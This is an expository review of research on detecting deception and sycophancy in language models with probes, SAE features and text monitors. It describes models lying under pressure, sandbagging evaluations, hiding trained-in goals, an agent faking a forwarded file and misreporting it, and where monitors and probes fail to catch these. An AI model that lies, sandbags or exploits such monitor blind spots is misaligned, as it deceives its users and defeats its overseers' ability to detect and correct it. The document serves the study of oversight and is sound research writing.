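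There is better evidence that the direction affects behaviour. Adding it to the activations made the model answer honestly when a user had told it to lie, and subtracting the direction made an otherwise honest model claim that the world's highest mountain is in the United States.

### A probe for strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested whether such simple training data could produce a detector for more realistic deception. They used two datasets to train logistic-regression probes on activations of Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One used the contrasting instructions of Zou and colleagues. The other contained responses to simple scenarios in which the model plays a character with an incentive to lie.

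In the dataset of contrasting instructions, the model receives a system prompt to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the same factual statement as its supposed answer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the probe trained on this dataset and leaves out the last five tokens of the statement. The text stops at "The blue whale is the", before the words that make the sentence true or false, so the probe can learn only from the instruction's effect on the activations.

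The tests used answers that Llama itself produced. In the insider-trading test, the model acts as a trading bot that receives a confidential tip, which company policy forbids it to trade on. If it makes the trade anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and the model can confess or lie. In another test, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Other tests put it in fictional scenarios where an AI has a reason to lie.

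Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the dataset. When they set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. They conclude that such probes are promising for future monitoring but not yet good enough as a robust defence.

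The two sets of figures use different non-deceptive examples. The AUROC compares deceptive answers with honest answers in the same scenarios, whereas the 1% is the false positive rate on unrelated chat. According to Apollo Research's summary of its own work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), the probe is far less active on unrelated chat. Apollo thinks this suggests that the probe may partly detect text related to deception rather than actual deception. The false positive rate on honest answers to awkward questions could therefore be well above 1%.

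One mistake that Apollo Research describes is a false alarm when the model honestly confesses to an earlier deception. Another arises because the probe averages its scores over every token of a response, which can mislead even when the individual scores are reasonable. Suppose a 40-token answer contains one false word, which scores 0.9, and every other token scores 0.1. The mean is 0.12. An honest confession of the same length, with ten tokens about the earlier lie at 0.8 and thirty others at 0.1, has a higher mean of 0.275. Using the highest token score instead would correctly rank the false answer as more deceptive, but a single odd token could then set off an alarm.

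Results depended considerably on the training data and reading position. The probe trained on role-playing scenarios separated honest from deceptive answers well, but could not tell deceptive answers from ordinary chat. A probe on SAE activations did consistently somewhat worse. Another version added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No" after each response, and read the activations there. It told deceptive answers from ordinary chat almost perfectly.

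Apollo also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and asked it whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, although Apollo had put more effort into improving the probes. The tests therefore don't show that a probe detects deception that a reader of the text would miss, and detecting such deception is the main reason for looking inside the model. Apollo says it would like to see tests in which the transcript doesn't make the deception obvious.

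It is also unclear whether the insider-trading test involves strategic deception. Smith and colleagues, including Chughtai, who also worked on the probe, point out that the prompt effectively tells the model to play a bot with an elaborate persona. The model may be deceiving its manager, or it may be writing the part of a deceptive trader for a user who knows the manager doesn't exist.

### One direction or several

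A single probe can cover rogue traders, fictional liars and deliberate underperformance only if their activations share something. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) compares the idea that probes detect a single deception direction with three alternatives: they detect a subspace of several dimensions, a cone of related directions, or only a correlate of deception, such as entropy (a measure of uncertainty).

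In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) counted the directions in models' activations that separate their deceptive arguments from their honest ones. They found one such direction, removed it, looked for another in what remained, and repeated this. They found about 20 directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. This is strong evidence that no single direction carries all the information. There may still be fewer kinds of deception than directions, because a model may represent one distinction redundantly, and later probes may pick up differences in style between the two sets of arguments.

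Natarajan and colleagues took 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, exaggeration, evasion, concealment, forgery and overt lies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a pair of contrasting instructions for each. For concealment, the honest instruction is to be transparent about the basis for claims, and the dishonest one is to hide how the model knows things or omit relevant context. The dishonest instruction for "backstab" is to adjust claims to what the listener wants to hear, which is close to sycophancy. Seven more pairs covered innocent behaviour such as joking and role-play.

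They trained a linear probe for each pair of instructions on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using the same factual statements each time, and tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own answers. The table compares the probe trained with the original honest-or-deceptive instructions to the best targeted probe for each dataset. It shows results for five of the datasets and the mean of all ten.

| Test dataset | AUROC, original instructions | AUROC, best targeted probe |
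|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Producing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Standing by an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

An AUROC of 0.374 means the original probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

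The figures for targeted probes are a best case, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. Some of the gain could be luck, because they had 16 probes to choose from and the smallest dataset has only 54 examples. The single probe that did best on separate validation examples had a mean of only 0.721.

Two checks suggest that the gain is partly real. The researchers split each dataset in half many times, and the best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated artificial datasets for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the original one on 12 of 16, but was among the top three for its own type on only eight. Knowing the type of deception in advance helps, but the matching probe is often not the best one.

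Even the best AUROC, 0.797, is far too low for a usable alarm. If the scores for the two classes followed bell curves with equal spread, it would correspond to a recall of about 12% at a 1% false positive rate.

It is less clear how much of this weakness comes from the variety of deception. The original instructions scored only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance in Gemma 2 9B, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported at least 0.96 on all their datasets in a model almost eight times as large. Boxo and colleagues found that probes detect deception better in larger models, so the choice of model may explain part of the gap, but Natarajan and colleagues did not repeat their comparison of targeted probes on a larger model.

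Natarajan and colleagues repeated a related analysis, of what makes one probe better than another, on Llama-3.3-70B. The choice of instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance in both models, while the layer and the subject of the factual statements each explained only a few per cent. They infer that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The result fits this reading, but it would also be expected if the probes detect the effects of a particular instruction. The training labels record which instruction the model received, and a model told to deceive may differ internally from one that deceives for its own ends.

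The 16 types are also not fully separate. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, so these six probably share a direction. The deception probes fell into four groups, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeit evidence. Many different probes did well on several of the artificial datasets. Deception most plausibly corresponds to a few partly overlapping directions, which would rule out the simplest kind of universal lie detector but not a detector that combines several signals.

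Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception they fear most and build a probe for it. Such a probe may miss a kind that nobody anticipated. Running many probes at once covers more kinds but produces more false alarms. If 16 probes each flagged 1% of honest answers, and their errors were independent, about 15% of honest answers would set off at least one. The share would be smaller if the probes tended to flag the same honest answers. *Telling FIBS* (2026) instead concludes from the same findings that a universal detector would need more varied training data and probes more expressive than a single weighted sum.

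Researchers have much less evidence about concealment than about false claims. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation by agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 57% of cases at a 2% false positive rate and 19% at 1%. A combined detector for all three kinds had an AUROC of 0.943, and most of its positive cases were falsifications. The probes used the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of agents that ran on another, Gemini. They could detect signs of deception in the transcript, but not an intention that left no trace there.

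## Whether deception probes hold on new data

An AUROC of 0.99 is little evidence that a probe detects deception if the answers researchers counted as lies were mistakes or role-play. Even with good labels, a probe that is almost perfect on one dataset can do worse than guessing on another.

### Deciding what counts as a lie

Smith and colleagues describe a case that may not count as lying, from an early version of LIARS' BENCH, a collection of lies by open models that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help to create a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. A model that normally answers correctly but now picks a wrong letter seems to be lying to prevent harm. However, Google's Gemma 3 often added that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan, which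 defeats the purpose of a lie. Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemma gave a wrong letter as a compromise between its training to refuse and the user's demand for a letter. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the prompts.

Models also seem to recognise many test scenarios as artificial. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the system prompts from the MASK benchmark and asked whether such prompts were likely in real use. The larger, newer models judged most of them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of the person behind a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. Asking about realism may itself raise the suspicion, so these answers don't prove that a model regards a scenario as fiction while responding to it.

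Some deception labels reflect the instruction a model received rather than what it did. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* instructed Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. In 29 to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive, the model still gave the correct answer. The probe separated these examples from honest answers as well as it separated actual lies from honest answers, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in both cases. It had evidently learned to detect the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model followed it.

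Instead of giving a model such instructions, researchers can train it to hide something. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it by reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of open models with trained-in secrets and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 models of their own and looked for the hidden belief in tasks unlike those used in training.

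Some of these models had been trained to believe that the user is a woman, or that the user is a man, and to deny knowing it. Cooney and colleagues asked them to translate sentences such as "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. An older model trained to believe that the user is a woman still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. The new models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the intended belief in 78% of cases. This is fairly good evidence of a belief, because a model can often complete such a task without using what it secretly knows about the user.

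Cooney and colleagues also discarded any response in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Smith and colleagues warn that when labels come from written reasoning, every lie in the dataset contains explicit language about deceiving someone, so a detector of that language scores as well as a detector of deception. Lies would count as honest if the model's reasoning never mentioned deception. Cooney and colleagues accept that the problem is partly circular, since showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can expose in at least one setting.

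*AgentDecept* instead compares the model's words with a log, using agents that handle email, shopping and payments. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file under the original file name, sent it, and told the user that it had forwarded the printable label. The log shows what the agent knew at each turn, so there is little doubt that its report was misleading. However, as in Apollo Research's tests, the lies are visible in the transcript.

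### From one dataset to another

In one independent test, a researcher used three datasets released by Apollo Research, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. For each of five open Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the researcher trained a separate probe on each dataset, then tested it on held-out examples from that dataset and on the other two datasets. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on the same dataset, but 0.468 across the 30 tests on a different dataset, slightly worse than guessing.

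Some probes were consistently worse than chance on a new kind of deception, which the average does not show. Probes trained on role-play had an AUROC of only 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually gave honest answers the higher deception score. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.84, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new kind of deception to know to do this. The difference in format may partly explain the result, because the role-play dataset consists of free dialogue and the sandbagging dataset of multiple-choice answers. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging had an AUROC of at least 0.99 even for the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that they found a shortcut in that dataset.

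*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports similar failures in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Probes trained on contrasting instructions reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out examples of the same kind. On lies from MASK, they scored 0.753 in the 12-billion-parameter model and between 0.147 and 0.217 in the other three. In the two larger models, retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the new dataset did not improve the average result, which suggests that the choice of layer does not explain their failures.

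The same paper tested whether probes merely detect uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the model's predictions. Removing the part of the activations that correlates with entropy lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, which is strong evidence that they do not. The paper also claims to refute the view that deception is a single direction, because a probe limited to the direction of greatest variation scored only 0.61 to 0.80. That argument is weak because a logistic regression on the full activation also uses a single direction, and it scored almost perfectly. The failures across datasets are much better evidence that no one direction covers all kinds of deception.

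The lies in LIARS' BENCH vary in what the model lies about. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples from a separate dataset of chat responses and tested them on four parts of the benchmark. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression at two depths of Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The last column is for a probe they trained on one half of the test data and tested on the other. That probe reads the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

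| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example by claiming to be human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The last column shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the lies from the honest answers in most of these cases, but the probes trained on other lies didn't detect it. More complicated probes didn't detect it either, and their average AUROC was similar to or lower than that of logistic regression.

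The bottom row is a near-complete reversal, and Moustafa and colleagues report that one also appeared in the original benchmark's results, with an AUROC of 0.12 in Llama 3.3 70B. They infer that models represent a false denial of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way from an ordinary fabrication. A simpler explanation may be that the probe reacts to dangerous content. The lies in this part are denials such as "I don't know how to do that", while the honest answers admit to dangerous knowledge, so such a probe would rank them the wrong way round. Cooney and colleagues also found errors in the benchmark's questions about harmful topics, which makes some labels doubtful.

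### Changes of style

A probe may also fail when the kind of lie stays the same and only the style changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested this by telling Gemma 3 models to answer like a pirate, in Shakespearean English, like a child, or in a formal, slangy, robotic, poetic or sarcastic style. Each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples. The probe was trained only on plain answers. Its mean AUROC over the eight styles was 0.652 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.759 for 4 billion, 0.609 for 12 billion and 0.485 for 27 billion. The paper suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which changes their activations more.

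Training on varied styles appeared to solve the problem. The training data for a new probe also included pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers. On the other four styles, the probe had a mean AUROC of 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the largest. The paper concludes that narrow training data was the sole cause of the collapse in the largest model.

Most of the new probe's improvement came from reading a different layer. The probe that collapsed in the largest model read layer 27, and its mean score on the four test styles was 0.485. The new one read layer 34, where a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921 on the same styles. Varied training raised this to 0.983, a smaller but worthwhile gain. On plain answers, probes at both layers scored about 1.000, so testing only on those could not have shown a developer which layer to choose.

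### Models trained to keep a secret

All of the Gemma 3 results come from models that had instructions to deceive. A deployed model with a hidden aim would have acquired it in training, and Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors carry over to that case. They compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe is their version of the one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on contrasting instructions.
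- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no reply to the question whether it has just lied. Its training examples include that question.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions about other subjects and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.
- A judge, the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer.

The metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows medians for the three detectors other than the judge.

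| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained secrets | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached 0.82 on the trained secrets, but it had an advantage because the researchers had verified the hidden beliefs by looking for them in the same written reasoning the judge reads.

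To find the cause of the drop, Cooney and colleagues skipped the extra training and gave ordinary models the secret about the user's gender in a system prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still performed poorly, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie with or without the training. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the training had caused its drop.

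All four detectors worked better on instructed lies in more capable models, across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. This is encouraging for future monitoring, but nobody knows whether the trend holds for trained secrets, which Cooney and colleagues tested in only two closely related models. They think detectors of this quality might help alongside other tools in an audit, but would not justify confidence that a model has no hidden goal.

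### SAE features labelled as deception

An SAE feature whose label mentions deception could be used to detect lies without examples of lies, but only if it is active when a model lies. The Claude 3 Sonnet study left open whether such features are. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla, 2025) tested 38 models in a situation where lying helped them reach a goal, and models from every family lied. In the Llama and Gemma models with available SAEs, features automatically labelled as deception were rarely active during these lies. Steering more than 100 deception-related features also did not stop the lying.

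The SAE may still have contained information that distinguishes deceptive answers. In an insider-trading test, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the feature labels and plotted the SAE features' activity, which formed visibly different patterns for deceptive and compliant answers. They call their results preliminary, and a pattern in a plot is weaker evidence than a score on held-out examples. But the contrast is what one would expect if "deception" features mostly track text about deception.

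Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on all 131,072 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 27B, using labelled examples instead of relying on the features' names. On the four parts of LIARS' BENCH, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.48 with these features and 0.50 with the ordinary activations. Using the SAE's features therefore didn't solve the problem of transfer.

### A larger and more varied training set

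The best results so far come from *Telling FIBS*, which FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published in October 2026. Its training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including trivia, deception games and agents that misreport what their tools returned. Each deceptive transcript ends with a statement that contradicts a well-known fact or something in the transcript. The researchers estimate that under 1% of the labels are wrong.

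About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. The reply may be true or false, whether the earlier answer was honest or a lie. The label depends only on this final reply, so a lie followed by an honest confession counts as honest. A probe that reacts to the earlier lie will therefore make many mistakes in training, which should discourage the false alarms on confessions that Apollo Research saw.

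The researchers trained four kinds of probe, each using six layers. The two simpler kinds, one linear and the other a small neural network, read a single token near the end of the transcript and average their scores across layers. The two more complex kinds combine information from many tokens and all the layers. One summarises how the activations vary together over the final exchange. The other, called the axial probe, is a small network of the same kind as a language model. To score a transcript, the researchers insert a question about honesty and run the probe twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They then subtract one score from the other, which cancels out anything about the conversation that affects both equally.

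One study tested probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do a second task the user had not asked for. After each step, the agent was asked a follow-up question about unrequested or hidden actions, and the probe was applied to its activations at that question. Language models acting as text monitors rated how suspicious the transcript was up to the same step. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for sabotage, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena, where agents work with high privileges on computer systems, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

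These differences are small, but they grow when false alarms have to be rare. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe flagged more steps than every text monitor on each of the three largest agents in the comparison. For Qwen3.5-397B, one of the complex probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model.

The text monitors were at a disadvantage because they had no access to the agent's reasoning or system prompt, whereas the probes read its activations, which can carry information from everything in its context. The monitors might also have been stronger if they had used commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5, but the providers blocked too many of the requests. However, a probe could not do well just by detecting the secret instructions. Steps before the agent started its secret task counted as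 innocent, so such a probe would have raised false alarms on them.

*Telling FIBS* also tested the probes on seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained, plus a new one that secretly promotes a fictional cloud provider. Each model denied having a hidden goal, sometimes falsely and sometimes truthfully. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with secrets about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately fails at mathematics. The 0.63 rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers think that the model may not believe it has the goal until it sees this example.

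The probe may not account for most of this apparently large improvement on the AUROC of 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues found. The researchers removed doubtful cases by keeping only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning and honest denials that the monitor did not flag. They also tried a baseline without a probe, which compares the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" in reply to the follow-up question. This baseline worked as well as the axial probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908.

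A probe can miss a model's secret, as happened with the model that promotes the cloud provider. That model pursues its goal only when the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers, at a 2% false positive rate, but only 2% of its false denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model in effect believes it has no hidden goal when it talks to free users. If so, someone who audits it under the wrong conditions would find nothing.

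### Censored Chinese models

Researchers planted most of these secrets. Models developed in China offer a more natural test, since many of them repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, and outsiders know the facts. *Telling FIBS* took 90 such questions from earlier work on censored models and sampled many answers from each of six models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood, and only answers rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100 were kept.

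All four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. None of the probes had been trained specifically for this subject, so this is one of the better demonstrations of transfer. The same models sometimes answered truthfully, which suggests that at least some of their false answers contradict information the models contain.

Some of the false answers may not have been lies, because a model trained on censored text may have learned some falsehoods as fact. Dropping the answers with middling ratings also made the task easier. A reader who knew the facts could identify the falsehoods from the text alone, and so could Claude. The test mainly shows that a probe could help an operator whose only available text monitors are censored in the same way.

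### Training on a handful of lies

A developer who discovers real deception will probably have only a few examples of it, and far more of honest behaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the honest examples can make up for the shortage of deceptive ones. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's answers to MASK, using only questions the model had answered correctly when nothing pushed it to lie.

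When the training data had only 1 to 10 dishonest answers, using 340 honest answers instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.055. With 50 to 150 dishonest answers, the gain was only 0.007. A developer with very few dishonest answers would therefore benefit from using all the honest answers available.

Synthetic examples helped with a simpler task, detecting spam. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o mini write imitations of 1 to 10 real spam emails. Doubling the number of examples with these imitations helped about as much as doubling it with real emails. Increasing the number ten or twenty times with imitations made the probes worse, probably because the probes learned the imitations' style.

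The MASK probes were tested on examples from the dataset they were trained on, so their results don't show that training on a few lies is enough for a probe to detect new kinds. Spam probes trained on emails were tested on text messages, where the extra negative examples raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 3 percentage points. More honest examples may therefore help a probe detect the kinds of lies in its training data without helping it detect other kinds.

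### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is about training data. On SHADE-Arena, the FIBS probes kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 transcripts to about 153,000. Every set drew on all 28 sources, so the improvement came from more data rather than more variety. Small but varied datasets have helped less. Moustafa and colleagues combined fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, but the mixture was never the best training set for any part of LIARS' BENCH. When Cooney and colleagues tried the varied instructions of Natarajan and colleagues, median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Variety probably helps most when it keeps the probe from relying on a shortcut, as the honest confessions in FIBS do, and when there is enough data for the probe to learn what the cases have in common.

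The probes also differ in what they read. Both the Did-You-Lie probe and the FIBS probes rely on asking the model about its honesty, which turns an omission or a secret action into a plain true or false statement. Asking doesn't make a probe reliable by itself, since a follow-up probe trained by Moustafa and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.41.

Another difference is who wrote the text. Other models or people wrote nearly all of the FIBS transcripts, yet the probes worked on actions that the agents chose themselves, so text from other sources seems good enough for training. It is more of a problem in testing, because a result on such text, good or bad, doesn't show whether the probe would catch the model's own lies. The five small models in the cross-dataset test read answers by Llama 3.3 70B, and the model in *AgentDecept* read transcripts by Gemini.

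The same probe can look much better or worse depending on its threshold. Cooney and colleagues repeated an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 73.2%, compared with the 95 to 99% first reported. The correction did not change the AUROC.

A threshold that suits one kind of text may also be wrong for another. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that 1% of ordinary chat responses would be flagged. On the trained secrets, the Apollo probe then had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, close to guessing, although its AUROC was 0.75. If its scores for honest and deceptive responses followed two bell curves of equal width, the best possible threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The threshold therefore explains some of the apparent failure, but an operator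 would need labelled examples of the new lies to find a better one.

Small changes in the threshold can also greatly change how many deceptive runs a probe catches. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 19% of the 37 deceptive runs at a 1% false positive rate, 57% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. Recall here is per run, but the false positive rate is per turn, and runs average 16 turns. If false positives were independent across turns, a probe with a 2% rate would wrongly flag about 28% of non-deceptive 16-turn runs at least once.

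The recall figures for the FIBS probes on agents depend on a more favourable choice of threshold. The researchers set each threshold using the innocent steps in the test data, so that exactly 1% of them would trigger an alarm. They did the same for the text monitors, so the comparison between the two is fair. An operator, however, has to set the threshold before seeing the new data, so the actual false alarm rate may be higher or lower than planned.

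## Sycophancy: agreement and praise regardless of accuracy

Sometimes a model says something false because the user said it first. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts warrant. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguish three behaviours:

- Sycophantic agreement: the model repeats the user's claim, and the claim is false.
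- Genuine agreement: the model repeats the user's claim, and the claim is true.
- Sycophantic praise: the model praises the user extravagantly, whether or not the claim is true.

Suppose one user believes that 18 − 12 is 6, another believes that it is 5, and both ask a model whether they are right. The model tells both "Yes, that's right", although it answers 6 when asked neutrally. Only the reply to the second user is sycophantic, which a reader can tell by doing the subtraction. When the reader can't check the answer, a detector has to use the model's activations to determine whether the model represents the claim as false while agreeing with it.

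Vennemeyer and colleagues used only questions that the model reliably answered correctly, so that ordinary errors would not be counted as sycophancy. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best one and appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies.

Praise can't be checked in the same way, because whether someone deserves it depends on the context. A five-year-old may deserve praise for working out 18 − 12. The researchers had the user introduce himself as a mathematics professor, which made it clearly excessive to call him brilliant for a subtraction, and they counted all praise in their data as sycophantic. A direction found this way tracks praise whether or not the user has earned it, as does the sycophantic praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

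### A direction for each behaviour

The researchers wrote conversations about sums and simple facts in which they varied whether the user was right, whether the reply agreed, and whether it contained praise. They recorded the activation at the end of each reply and used difference in means to find a direction for each behaviour.

In layers 5 to 15 of Qwen3-30B, these directions separated sycophantic from genuine agreement only moderately, with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. In those layers, the model mainly distinguished agreement from disagreement. In layers 20 to 30, the AUROC was above 0.97. From layer 8 onwards, praise was easy to separate. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also reports the strongest signal in the middle layers of two other models, concentrated in a few attention heads, which move information between tokens.

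The directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers, but only 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the three behaviours separately.

However, two ordinary directions, one for agreement and one for truth, would produce the same pattern. Let the horizontal coordinate be 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let the vertical coordinate be $s$ if the reply is true and 0 if it is false. Sycophantic agreement is then at (1, 0), genuine agreement at (1, $s$), correct disagreement at (0, $s$) and incorrect disagreement at (0, 0). If all four are equally common, subtracting the mean of the other three gives

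$$d_{\text{sycophantic}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(1, -s), \qquad d_{\text{genuine}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(1, s),$$

and the cosine similarity of these two directions is

$$\frac{1 - s^2}{1 + s^2}.$$

The similarity is 1 when truth does not yet affect the activations ($s$ = 0) and falls to 0 when truth affects them as much as agreement does ($s$ = 1). The observed fall from 0.99 to 0.07 therefore doesn't require a special representation of sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not settle how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. A detector could work with or without a special representation, but if it relies on a truth direction, it will probably fail on new data where that direction fails.

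### Changing one behaviour at a time

If the behaviours are independent, steering one should not change the others. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over all layers, and the most affected other behaviour by 1.0. Praise was less independent in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9.

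The test set made part of this result inevitable. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with every correct claim and almost no wrong ones, so genuine agreement couldn't rise when the researchers strengthened sycophantic agreement, and sycophantic agreement could hardly fall when they weakened genuine agreement. Steering along a single direction for all agreement would have given the same result in both tests.

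A harder test used questions about popular misconceptions, such as whether there is a secret military base under Denver Airport. The model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered these figures to 45.3% and 6.0%. This is better evidence that steering can reduce sycophantic agreement while largely preserving agreement with true claims, but the reduction was small. The researchers also dropped the knowledge check for this test, so the model may have believed some of the misinformation.

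### Opinions

When a user asks the model to endorse an opinion, there may be no false claim for the model to represent. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether sycophancy about opinions shares a direction with sycophancy about facts. The assistant corrects a false claim in the factual conversations and takes a neutral position in the opinion conversations. The user then objects, and the reply counts as sycophantic if the model gives in. The table shows the AUROC of linear probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on both.

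| Model | Training examples | AUROC, factual | AUROC, opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The steering directions for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. A detector developed on sums might therefore work on opinions in one model but be of little use in another. In Llama, a probe trained on both kinds detected each with an AUROC of 0.92. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the two datasets may explain some of the failure to transfer.

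### Persona vectors

Composing and labelling thousands of conversations for each trait is laborious. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which automate the process. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. For sycophancy, it works as follows:

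1. The researcher describes the trait, for example as putting the user's approval before accuracy.
2. A language model turns the description into questions and contrasting system prompts, some asking for sycophantic answers and others for honest ones.
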